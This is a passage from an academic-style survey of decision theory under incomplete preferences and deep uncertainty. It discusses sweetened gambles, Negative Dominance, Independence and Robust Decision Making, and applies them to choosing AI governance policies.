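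The other argument is that only final outcomes matter. We choose gambles to get outcomes we prefer, so a gamble that cannot produce a preferred outcome seems to have nothing in its favour. One way to make this precise is to count a state for a gamble if we prefer its outcome there, and to ignore any state in which we have no preference. We should then prefer a gamble that is better in one state and worse in none. But this leads in a circle. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A, let B be unranked against both, and consider three gambles on three equally likely states:

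| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 has a better outcome than G2 in state 1, where A+ is better than A, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. So the rule ranks G1 above G2. It likewise ranks G2 above G3 because of state 2, and G3 above G1 because of state 3. Yet all three gambles give each outcome the same chance.

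The circle refutes only this stronger rule. Statewise Maximality just allows us to lack a preference, so someone could accept it without accepting the stronger rule. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the argument from final outcomes supports both rules or neither. They propose counting the considerations in favour of each outcome instead of the overall verdicts. Creative freedom favours the plain gamble on heads and the sweetened one equally strongly on tails, so it cancels out. Money favours the sweetened gamble on heads and the plain one on tails, but the sweetened gamble pays $1,000 more on average. So the things Patricia cares about, taken together, favour the sweetened gamble.

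### Whether it matters which side of the coin

There is also a direct argument against refusing the sweetened gamble. Suppose we reverse the plain gamble, so that Patricia becomes a banker on heads and an artist on tails. The sweetened gamble beats this reversed gamble in both states. If she is indifferent between the plain gamble and its reverse, transitivity requires her to prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one too. So she can refuse it only if she cares which side of a fair coin goes with which career.

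Francis and Gustafsson argue that she cannot reasonably care. They assume the sure-thing principle, which says that in comparing two gambles we can ignore any state where both have the same outcome. We add a third outcome that is worse than either career in every way that matters to Patricia, such as unemployment, and consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
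|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artist | banker | unemployed |
| 2 | unemployed | banker | artist |
| 3 | banker | unemployed | artist |
| 4 | banker | artist | unemployed |

Each gamble after the first differs from the one above it by a swap between two equally likely states, and each swap is between unemployment and a career. Patricia can compare those outcomes, so she should be indifferent to each swap. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These differ only in that artist and banker have changed places, so she should be indifferent to that swap too.

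A defender of refusal could reject the sure-thing principle, but that position is uncomfortable in practice. Suppose a government must choose between two draft treaties, each of which will lead to Slow or Staged depending on which of two countries wins a vote. The countries are equally likely to win. The second treaty swaps the policies that follow from each country's victory and costs slightly less to run. Statewise Maximality permits the government to sign the more expensive treaty, although both offer the same chances of the same policies.

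Taking the sweetened gamble has its own awkward consequences, however. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) defends Hare, who cautiously recommended choosing by the probabilities of outcomes, against the charge that his view sometimes requires a gamble that cannot turn out better. It then argues that the view has a worse problem. As Lederman describes Doody's point, people with gaps in their preferences may have to take a gamble that is better in no state and worse in most. We can construct a case with five equally likely tickets:

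| Gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | artist + $1,000 | artist + $2,000 | artist + $3,000 | artist + $4,000 | banker |
| Sweetened | banker + $1 | artist + $1,001 | artist + $2,001 | artist + $3,001 | artist + $4,001 |

The sweetened gamble offers the same five lives with an extra dollar each, so it stochastically dominates the plain one. But it is worse on tickets 2, 3 and 4, and the outcomes on tickets 1 and 5 are unranked. When the ranking is complete, a stochastically dominant gamble can also be worse on most tickets, but it must then be better on at least one, and the sweetened gamble is better on none. Although we can see why someone would hesitate to choose it, we still think stochastic dominance is the better guide, because the only objection to the sweetened gamble depends on which life is assigned to which ticket.

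### Marbles and matchsticks

Someone who takes the sweetened gamble can still accept a weaker principle, Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second, whichever states those outcomes occur in. The principle allows Patricia to prefer the sweetened gamble, because a better-paid artist's life is better than an ordinary artist's. If the ranking of outcomes is complete, the principle requires only that a gamble not be ranked above another whose worst outcome is at least as good as the first gamble's best.

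Lederman shows that even this principle causes problems. His character Mira loves marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same is true of matchsticks, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. But she has no settled exchange rate between the two. One trade would give her four matchsticks for two marbles, and another would give her four marbles for two matchsticks. She does not prefer either trade to keeping what she has, or keeping what she has to either trade. Lederman's Hard Game offers her a coin flip between the two trades.

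On average, the game gives Mira one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would gladly accept, and that is a reason to play. But she prefers neither possible result to what she has, so Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the game. Lederman finds it bizarre to think that she should. Mira cannot choose between the two trades and keeping what she has. If a coin flip between the trades replaced them, it would be strange for the choice to become obvious, since she does not care about coin flips for their own sake.

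If that were all, we could simply deny that Mira has to go by averages when a gamble mixes the two goods. The difficulty is that a much more widely accepted principle leads to the same result. Independence says that A is at least as good as B exactly when, for any gamble C, some chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance of B and otherwise C. In other words, the part that two gambles share makes no difference to which is better. We can derive the conflict from three gambles on a fair four-sided die, with the change in matchsticks first in each pair and the change in marbles second:

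| Gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original die | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, −4) |
| Improved die | (4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) | (4, −4) |
| Hard Game | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) | (4, −2) |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good for Mira as what she has, because only one good is at stake and she values it linearly. The same is true of an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
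2. The original die is an even chance of playing one or the other of these games. By Independence, it is also exactly as good as what she has.
3. The improved die adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another, so it is better than what she has.
4. On a 2 or a 3, the improved die gives her four marbles and an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none. This is exactly as good as (−2, 4). On a 1 or a 4, it gives her four matchsticks and an even chance of losing four marbles or none, which is exactly as good as (4, −2).
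5. By Independence again, the improved die is exactly as good as the Hard Game. So the Hard Game is better than what she has, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that the conflict arises whenever incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of outcomes. For this argument, the range must include the mixed outcomes in the table, and there must be trades in each direction that Mira cannot rank against keeping what she has. She can still have some views about trade-offs. If a marble might be worth anything from a third of a matchstick to three matchsticks, both trades in the Hard Game remain unranked, but she will give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Lederman also shows that the conflict remains even if Mira avoids risk or values each extra marble less than the last, as long as she keeps to Independence.

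People who would let Patricia refuse the sweetened gamble already reject Independence, so this result doesn't require them to give up anything more. But Mira's case raises a separate problem for them. Suppose one coin flip takes four matchsticks from her on heads and gives her four on tails, and another takes two marbles on heads and gives her four on tails. On average, the first is worth nothing to her and the second is worth one marble. Choosing the second instead of the first leaves her four matchsticks up and two marbles down on heads, and four matchsticks down and four marbles up on tails. She may well not prefer either of these changes to no change, in which case Statewise Maximality permits her to take the worthless gamble. Statewise Maximality therefore conflicts with a standard way of valuing gambles that involve only one good, even without assuming Independence.

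### Two people and one coin

The argument of Tarsney and colleagues, in the paper they later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2025), does not use Independence or numerical scores. Patricia and another person, Paul, each face an uncertain career, and we choose between two gambles on the same fair coin:

| Gamble | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Patricia | artist | banker |
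| Split | Paul | banker | artist |
| Together | Patricia | artist + $1,000 | banker |
| Together | Paul | artist + $1,000 | banker |

Split always produces one artist and one banker. Together produces either two better-paid artists or two bankers. If an artist's life and a banker's are unranked, then two outcomes that differ only in one person's career should be unranked too. So an artist and a banker are unranked against two artists and against two bankers, and small pay rises don't change this. Every possible outcome of Together is therefore unranked against every possible outcome of Split, and by Negative Dominance, Together is not better than Split.

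But each person has a better prospect under Together. Split gives Patricia an even chance of being an artist or a banker, and Together gives her the same chances with more money if she is an artist. The same is true of Paul. So it seems that Together must be better overall. This reasoning relies on a form of Pareto dominance for gambles, which we can call the prospects principle. Suppose each person is as likely to exist under one gamble as under the other. If the first gamble gives everyone at least as high a chance of reaching every level of life, and gives someone a higher chance of reaching some level, then it is better.

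The rule that produced the circle with G1, G2 and G3 produces the same circle if we replace the three states with three people. This counts against using the rule to avoid the conflict by saying that two better-paid artists are better than an artist and a banker, because one person gains and the other's two careers are unranked.

The argument also applies to other kinds of gap in a ranking. We can replace the two people with two groups, and the careers with any two ways things might go for a group that leave the whole outcomes unranked. We can also replace one career with never existing. This threatens the theories described earlier that subtract a constant from each person's welfare and use a range of constants, because on those theories adding a person may make the world neither better nor worse. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman,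 Tarsney and Spears, 2024) shows that, given some basic conditions, combining Independence with a principle close to the prospects principle yields a generalized version of these theories. Negative Dominance rules out that version too, unless only one constant is left.

### Accepting completeness

Both arguments fail if the ranking of outcomes has no gaps, and Tarsney and colleagues present theirs as an argument for completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps are another argument for it. But principles about gambles are a surprising way to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. The value of a life seems more basic, so if the two lives are unranked, perhaps we should give up the principles.

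Lederman (2025), by contrast, argues from the impartiality of morality that some possible situations are unranked, in *Pareto for the People*, a talk based on work with Jeremy Goodman. The argument works even if we can completely rank how well off people are and even if all populations are the same size. Tarsney and colleagues discuss a different problem, which arises for infinite outcomes. Given fairly weak assumptions, no complete ranking of these outcomes has a finite description, so nobody could write one down or put it into an AI.

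Someone who ranks AI policies by dominance can accept completeness and keep the method, but has to reinterpret it. Agreement among standards is still evidence about which outcome is better, but gaps in the ranking now show only that we don't know which complete ranking is correct, as on the ignorance reading. Choosing any maximal option is then no longer enough. We should ask how likely each standard is to be correct and how much is at stake if it is, which requires the kind of information that dominance was supposed to let us do without.

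### Giving up Independence

Lederman is most interested in giving up Independence while keeping both the gaps and Negative Dominance. He proves that a consistent theory can do this and also respect stochastic dominance. On this theory, a gamble is worth its average if every pair of its possible outcomes is ranked. A coin flip that gives Mira four of each good on heads and takes two of each on tails is as good as one extra marble and one extra matchstick, because she prefers one outcome to the other. The Hard Game has the same average, but its outcomes are unranked against each other, so she need not play. The theory seems to capture what makes the game hard, although Lederman has doubts about whether it is correct.

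If we gave up Independence, we could no longer safely assess a risky AI policy in parts. An analyst might estimate how good a treaty would be if ratified and how good the fallback would be if not, then combine the two. Independence guarantees that replacing either part with something exactly as good leaves the whole exactly as good. Without it, two analysts could agree about every part of a policy and still reach different verdicts because they had divided it up differently. Giving up Independence also does not help with the Patricia and Paul argument, which does not rely on it.

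### Giving up the prospects principle

Some reasons to doubt the prospects principle have nothing to do with gaps. Suppose one gamble gives two people a welfare of 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails. A second gives one of them 1.01 and the other 0, and the coin decides who gets which. The second gamble gives both people better prospects, but an egalitarian may prefer the first because it guarantees them equal welfare. It is also not obvious that a prospect is good for anyone in itself, since we do not benefit from how our lives might have gone.

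The principle also conflicts with Negative Dominance in an infinite case that Tarsney and colleagues construct, even if the ranking of outcomes is complete. Suppose a process creates groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a one-third chance of stopping after each group. Everyone in the last group has a welfare of −1, and everyone in the earlier groups has a welfare of 1. Anyone who comes to exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life. But the last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups combined, so total welfare is certain to be −1. If we swap the good and bad lives, everyone's chance of a good life falls to one third, and total welfare is certain to be 1. By the prospects principle, the first version is better. But if outcomes are better when total welfare is higher, then by Negative Dominance the first version cannot be better. So at least one of the two principles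 has exceptions.

Giving up the prospects principle would be a serious problem for officials. A new AI policy will leave some people better off and others worse off, and nobody can say in advance who. One outcome will therefore almost never Pareto-dominate another, and at best a policy will improve everyone's prospects. Without the principle, we could not conclude that such a policy is better. Officials would have to tell citizens that they had rejected a policy that improved everyone's prospects, on the ground that none of its possible outcomes was better overall.

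### Giving up Negative Dominance

Like completeness, this response answers both arguments. Francis and Gustafsson support it with an example of two job packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain package, because it is better on average in both respects. But they may not prefer it to either package in the coin flip, in which case their preference violates Negative Dominance.

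Whether that seems acceptable depends on why the packages are unranked. Suppose the value of a vacation day is vague. If a day is worth more than $3,000, the package with 55 days is better than the plain one. If it is worth less than about $1,333, the package with $200,000 is better. Whatever the value, the plain package is better than at least one of the two packages in the coin flip, though not always the same one. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that the appeal of Negative Dominance is explained by a weaker principle, which says that a gamble is better only if, on every way of completing the ranking, some outcome of it is better than some outcome of the other. The plain package meets this condition. So does Together, because on every way of completing the ranking, either two better-paid artists or two bankers are better than one of each.

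People who agree with Broome that gaps in a ranking are vagueness can give up Negative Dominance fairly easily. It is harder for those who think the gaps are real, since they deny that filling them in would tell us anything about value. Lederman complains that Mira would have to care about some feature of the whole game beyond its prizes, and calls this a fetish. Francis and Gustafsson make the same accusation against Negative Dominance, which they think gives too much weight to overall verdicts and too little to the money, vacation or freedom that the verdicts are about. We find Francis and Gustafsson's argument more convincing when the things that matter can be measured and averaged, as salary can, than when they can't.

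Suppose the government in the four-policy example could also adopt a Hybrid policy, which scores 6.9 for safety, 4.9 for benefit and 6.4 for correction, each 0.1 below the midpoint between Slow's and Staged's scores. When half the weight is on safety, benefit or correction, Hybrid's weighted averages are 6.275, 5.775 and 6.15 respectively. It scores higher than Slow only when half the weight is on benefit, and narrowly higher than Staged only when half is on safety, so it is unranked against both.

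Suppose the government could instead leave the decision to the next parliament, which is equally likely to choose Slow or Staged. At every permitted weighting, this gamble scores 0.1 more on average than Hybrid. If we go by those averages, which Independence supports, leaving the decision to parliament is better than Hybrid, although neither Slow nor Staged is. Levi's rule is consistent with this ranking, because no permitted weighting makes Hybrid the best of the three policies. Lederman rejects a similar explanation for Mira, because he does not see why she should be free to keep what she has when offered either trade alone, but not when offered both.

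Giving up Negative Dominance therefore lets officials rank some gambles that it would leave unranked, but their scores must then measure the distances between policies as well as their order. The order alone was enough to show that Fast is better than Closed on every criterion. To show that the gamble is better than Hybrid, officials need to know that Hybrid falls below the midpoint between Slow and Staged. The shortfall is 0.1, which is probably smaller than the error in any score they could assign.

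## Robust satisficing when probabilities are missing

Officials could compare Hybrid with leaving the decision to parliament because they knew that parliament was equally likely to choose Slow or Staged. Many questions about AI involve deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not support definite probabilities for the possible outcomes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a treaty on AI will still be in force in thirty years.

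*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes W. E. Walker and colleagues' scale of how deep uncertainty can be. Just below certainty, we can give each outcome a probability. At the next level, we can list the outcomes but cannot say how likely they are, and at the level after that, we have no sound basis even for the list. At the bottom, we do not know what we do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level near the top for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 30%, but no single figure.

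Planners already make decisions under these conditions. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of Thames Estuary 2100, a project to protect central London from flooding for the next century. A river wall that was too low would leave historic areas exposed, and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional methods with new ones designed for deep uncertainty.

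### Robust Decision Making step by step

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed one of these methods, Robust Decision Making, around 2000. Analysts start with some policies and look for the futures in which each would do badly, instead of predicting the future and looking for the best policy in it.

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used the method to study whether governments should subsidize low-emission energy as well as taxing carbon. Standard economic theory favours a tax alone unless markets fail. But early adopters of a new technology may help others by lowering its price and showing how well it works, and nobody knew how large these benefits would be.

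Robalino and Lempert first built a simulation of a world economy whose energy users choose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The users differ in how much they care about cost and performance and how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology by asking others who have tried it, and its price may fall as more people use it.

The second step was to find a set of plausible futures. The model had more than 40 parameters, and the evidence on many of them was poor. Robalino and Lempert gave each uncertain parameter a range instead of a probability distribution. They then searched for combinations that reproduced current emissions and the energy market of 1995, and in which no new technology grew from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. The search produced 1,611 combinations. Over the following century, annual carbon emissions in these futures ranged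 from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

The third step was to define the strategies:

- Tax only: a carbon tax starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5% a year, but returns to its starting level if the world economy shrinks.
- Subsidy only: the government initially pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It stops when the technology has more than half the market, or if it has less than a fifth after 15 years.
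- Combined: the government uses both.

The fourth step was to compare the strategies. Testing every strategy against every combination would have taken too long and produced results that were hard to interpret, so Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to identify the parameters that most influenced whether low-emission technology caught on. They chose four: how far prices fall with use, how much users learn from one another, how much their preferences differ, and how much they dislike risk. They varied these four and the damage from climate change, and held everything else at its average.

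They measured regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best available option in a given scenario, here in the value of economic output between 1995 and 2045. The tax alone had the lowest regret when users were alike, they learned little from one another and prices fell little. When these effects were larger, the combined strategy did better. The subsidy alone was never a viable response.

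Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only at this point. They asked how likely the wider benefits of early adoption would have to be for the combined strategy to be the better choice. The threshold was odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of about a third. Two officials who put the probability at 40% and 90% could therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

As a last step, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. Apart from the cases they already knew about, the tax alone did better only in a few special cases, such as when users learned nothing from one another or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, chance affected the results so much that they could not tell which strategy was better.

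The conclusion depends on the model, and Robalino and Lempert conceded that their model of how people learn from one another was almost certainly a poor one. It also depends on their decision to judge outcomes by economic output. They needed some such standard to calculate regret, even though they could do most of the analysis without probabilities.

### Several meanings of "robust"

Robust satisficing means preferring options that do well enough across a wide range of plausible scenarios. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Researchers at RAND usually look for options with small regret instead. The two approaches can lead to different choices, and two people who use the same approach can also disagree.

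Consider two policies in four scenarios:

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If the pass mark is 5, X passes in three scenarios and Y in only one. If it is 4, Y passes in all four and X in three. So a small change in what we consider good enough reverses the ranking.

Minimising the largest regret favours Y, because X falls 3 points short of Y in scenarios 3 and 4, while Y never falls more than 2 points short of X. Comparing worst cases also favours Y, because its lowest score is 4 and X's is 1. But the worst-case rule would still favour Y if X scored 100 in the first three scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) discusses both rules as tools for climate policy and describes choosing by the worst case as often too conservative.

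Neither policy dominates the other, so each of these rules ranks a pair that dominance leaves unranked. We can also use the rules when a pair is unranked because people disagree about values. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND want a robust strategy to do well on different measures of value, and the disagreement over Slow and Staged was about the weights on safety, benefit and correction. When half the weight is on safety, Staged falls 0.25 short of Slow. When half is on benefit, Slow falls 1.25 short of Staged, and when half is on correction they are equal. These are the largest shortfalls for either policy under any permitted weighting, so Staged has the smaller maximum regret.

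This is a reason to choose Staged only if we assume that a point lost under one weighting matters as much as a point lost under another. Someone who puts half the weight on safety may not agree that the others' larger loss should outweigh their own. Mogensen and Thorstad set aside robustness to different values and discuss only uncertainty about the facts.

### Whether counting scenarios brings probabilities back

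The policy with the highest expected value on our best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. This is a reason to prefer robustness to maximizing expected value on a best guess, the approach John Broome recommended for climate change in 2012.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that several rules for choosing with a range of probabilities have a similar fault. We can picture the range as a committee in which each member holds one admissible set of probabilities. A rule like Levi's lets a single member make an option permissible, and choosing any maximal option is at least as permissive. If we go by the lowest expected value, only the most pessimistic member counts, and if we average the lowest and the highest, only two members do. At the other extreme, we could require an option that every member thinks best, but often there is none.

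A robust option is instead one that a large share of the committee finds acceptable. We then have to decide how to measure that share, and the simplest version of this problem arises when we count scenarios. The fraction of scenarios in which a policy passes equals its probability of passing if all the scenarios are equally likely. Suppose X passes in scenarios 1 to 3, and another policy, Y, passes only in scenario 4. X is ahead by three to one. But if we split scenario 4 into four versions, according to which of four companies leads in AI, Y is ahead by four to three, even though we have learned nothing new about the world or either policy.

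Counting sets of probabilities seems to have the same result. Robust Decision Making descends partly from a rule that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, which gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to such weights. Suppose the evidence allows a 10%, 20% or 60% chance that a treaty will fail, and we think each figure equally likely to be correct. Then we should think there is a 30% chance that the treaty will fail, the average of the three, even though the evidence was supposed to be too weak to support a single probability.

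Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the average is our probability only if one of the three figures is correct and we do not know which. Perhaps none is correct. The philosopher James Joyce holds that the right response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is an imprecise opinion, which only the committee as a whole represents. If so, the share of members who approve of a policy is not the probability that the policy is acceptable, just as winning 60% of the vote does not give a candidate a 60% chance of being the best one.

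They are not sure this will persuade people, for two reasons. First, writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. Second, the answer does not help anyone who counts scenarios, as most users of Robust Decision Making do, because exactly one scenario will come true.

The answer also leaves open how to weight the committee. Suppose we know only that the yearly risk of a catastrophe under some policy is between 1% and 10%, and we would accept up to 4%. The acceptable risks make up a third of that range. But we could describe the same possibilities by the average time until a catastrophe, which is 100 years at 1%, 25 years at 4% and 10 years at 10%. The acceptable times make up five sixths of that range. So most of the committee rejects the policy if we spread the weight evenly over the risks, but most of it approves if we spread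 the weight evenly over the times. This problem seems to us at least as serious as Savage's, and it remains even if the weights are not probabilities. We could rely only on verdicts that hold under every reasonable weighting, but then we would be back to a partial ranking.

### Why settle for good enough

We can seek a robust policy without satisficing. Under Starr's rule, we choose the option that is best, not merely acceptable, for the largest share of the possible probability assignments.

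Two well-known defences of satisficing do not settle whether we should use it to choose policies. Herbert Simon described people who look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, as we might when buying an apple. This saves effort, but Robust Decision Making already compares the policies side by side. Michael Slote argued that we may sometimes choose less than the best even when the best would require no extra sacrifice, for example by accepting a good price for a house when we could easily get a higher one. For policies, this argument might allow us to choose a dominated option. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid that result by treating robust satisficing as only one condition on a good choice. If several policies are good enough equally often, we can still use dominance to eliminate some of them.

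Their own defence compares the committee to an electorate. Starr's rule is like plurality voting, in which each member votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each member votes for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of members prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, these members may split evenly between them under plurality voting, and the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, most members who accept one version will presumably accept the other, so having two versions doesn't hurt the combined policy. Almost any policy can be divided into versions. Under Starr's rule, Staged could lose to Slow merely because someone had listed Staged with annual reviews and Staged with reviews every two years as separate options.

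Approval voting has this advantage only if the pass mark does not depend on which options are available. Regret depends on the available options, so adding one can change how the others rank. In the earlier example, Y's maximum regret was 2 and X's was 3. Suppose we add a policy Z that scores 9 in scenario 1 and 0 in the others. The best score in scenario 1 is now 9, so Y's maximum regret rises to 5 while X's stays at 3. X now ranks ahead of Y, although neither policy's scores have changed and Z, with a maximum regret of 9, is much worse than both. With a fixed pass mark, adding Z would not affect how X and Y rank.

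Lempert and two colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that irrelevant options should not affect the result. They also point out that a catastrophe is just as bad when it is unavoidable. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret.

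This is a good argument for a fixed pass mark when the aim is to avoid catastrophe, but a fixed pass mark ignores differences between failing scores. With a pass mark of 5, X and Y both fail in scenario 4, so that scenario does not help us choose between them, even though a score of 1 might mean extinction and a score of 4 a long recession. Using two pass marks, one for survival and one for a good outcome, would reduce the problem, but we would then have to justify two numbers, and either might be a disguised target.

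Mogensen and Thorstad think a different obstacle is the strongest. They compare approval voting with plurality voting, but there are many other systems. A better one might not use a pass mark, in which case the analogy would count against satisficing.

### When long-run effects leave almost nothing ranked

If we refuse to weight the committee and accept only its unanimous verdicts, we may rank hardly anything. Suppose policy A will save 1,000 more lives than policy B over the next ten years. A will also change the chance of a later catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people, and the evidence is consistent with anything from a reduction of one in a million to an increase of one in a million. That is up to 10,000 expected lives either way, so A's overall advantage is somewhere between −9,000 and 11,000 lives, and the two policies are unranked. They would stay unranked even if A saved another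 5,000 lives in the first ten years. To conclude that the original A is better, we would have to rule out an increase in risk of even one in ten million, and it is hard to imagine evidence about AI policy that precise.

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen argued that if we care about the long run and are permitted to choose any maximal option, we may be unable to rank even a donation that prevents malaria above one that grants wishes to sick children. The first clearly does more good in the short run, but both have much larger, unpredictable effects on the distant future.

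Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work addressed a further difficulty, unawareness, which means failing to think of a possibility that matters to the decision. In the example, we at least knew which catastrophe to consider. An official funding research on computer networks in the 1970s would probably not have thought of criminals locking a hospital's records and demanding a ransom. We cannot put even a rough range of probabilities on a possibility we have not thought of. We could group everything else into a catch-all category, but we would still have little idea whether its contents are good or bad.

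Broome's advice to use our best guess would restore the ranking. A is better than B if we guess that A raises the risk by less than one in ten million, and worse if we guess more. But two careful analysts could easily guess on opposite sides of that threshold, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The advice's main attraction is that it gives us something to act on, but the resulting verdict deserves very little confidence.

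Another remedy is to assume that unpredictable effects cancel out. This is reasonable when we have no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one. If I stop to talk to a stranger, I may slightly change the traffic and, eventually, who is born, but I have no reason to think this will make the future better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes such cases from those in which we have reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. AI policy seems to be the second kind. Restricting development may give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it may also let a less careful developer take the lead, and we can't assume that these considerations are equally strong.

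If we went back to counting the committee, the verdict would depend on exactly where the range ends, which we can't know under deep uncertainty. If we weight the possible changes in risk equally, A is better than B on 55% of the range. But if the largest possible increase were 1.5 in a million instead of 1 in a million, A would be better on only 44%.

A more radical remedy is to ignore the effects we are clueless about and decide on the rest. We would then choose A because it saves 1,000 lives in the first ten years. One objection is that this ignores most of what is at stake. Another is that the result depends on how we group the effects. Suppose A also shifts harm between two regions. We do not know which region will gain or by how much, but we know that together they will lose 5,000 lives. If we consider the regions separately, each effect is unclear, so we ignore both and choose A. If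 we consider them together, the loss is definite, so we choose B.

A policy that does well enough in all the scenarios we can think of may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in those we cannot. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument about unawareness but are not sure they endorse it. It seems plausible when unforeseen problems call for familiar resources. A government with experienced inspectors and money in reserve can respond to many emergencies it never planned for. The argument is less plausible when the policy itself might cause the problem, for instance if a future government used the inspectors to suppress its rivals. Users of Robust Decision Making ask participants to suggest new futures and strategies as the analysis goes on, which reduces unawareness but cannot remove it.

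All of these remedies rank A and B by adding something the evidence does not supply, such as a guess, a set of weights or a way of grouping effects. We think it is usually better to restrict the claim. Officials can say that A is better over the next ten years and that they do not know which policy is better overall. That may be enough to decide on, provided they do not present it as a conclusion about the long run.

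### Uses in AI policy

Climate policy still offers the clearest examples of these methods. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes an analysis that derived candidate policies from 100 model structures in the published literature, averaging over the uncertain parameters within each structure. The researchers then tested the candidates across all 100 structures and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. Accounting for the differences between models in this way led to faster cuts in emissions. The design uses probabilities for the parameters within a model but not for which model is right, so the researchers did not have to treat all uncertainty as equally deep.

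Analysts could do the same with rival models of AI progress. But according to *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on an online forum, nobody seems to be using large sets of simulated futures to test policies for governing AI. Much of the related work corresponds to the method's earlier steps. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and systematically varied the main uncertainties to construct five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities plateau. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, drew on a survey of existing strategy documents to set out six archetypal strategies and recommend several "no-regret" steps.

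Leading AI companies have adopted policies that say what safeguards they need before they deploy a more capable model. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that such policies can control one company's decisions but adapt poorly to shocks that affect everyone. It also argues that governance in general concentrates on preventing failures and gives too little attention to what happens when prevention fails. It proposes Robust Decision Making as an alternative framework.

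The climate studies' method is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. Robalino and Lempert could discard implausible futures because they had data on energy markets and on how fast earlier technologies had spread. Data on how advanced AI affects societies cover a much shorter period, so a model would have to allow a wider range of futures, and its results would depend more on what the modellers happened to include. Economic output is also a poor measure of success if one of the dangers is that people lose control of a rich and growing economy.

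Officials can still use part of the method without a large model. Suppose they agree that Slow would score 8 and Staged 6 if AI advances quickly and other countries adopt similar restrictions. They also agree that Slow would score 2 points less than Staged in every other future they consider. Slow then has the higher expected score only if the first future has a probability above 50%. If Staged would instead lead to disaster in that future and score 0, the threshold falls to 20%. The officials may never agree on the probability, but they now know that they need to investigate the first future, and that how badly Staged would do there matters as much as how likely that future is.

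## Proposals for steering AI without describing the best future

Robust methods compare policies that are already listed. Several writers on AI have tried to say, more generally, what direction society should take as AI overtakes human abilities, without describing where society should end up. We can ask of each proposal what it compares, what makes one option better than another, and which choices it settles.

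### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) recommends aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future. Society could aim for this without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it values. That would be one kind of viatopia, but MacAskill no longer assumes it would need to be long, since superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

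MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and piecemeal reform. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. Their record is bad, because later generations have found most of their ideals repellent. Piecemeal reformers, following Karl Popper, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy with them, but thinks that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and that we will need a way to decide which matter most.

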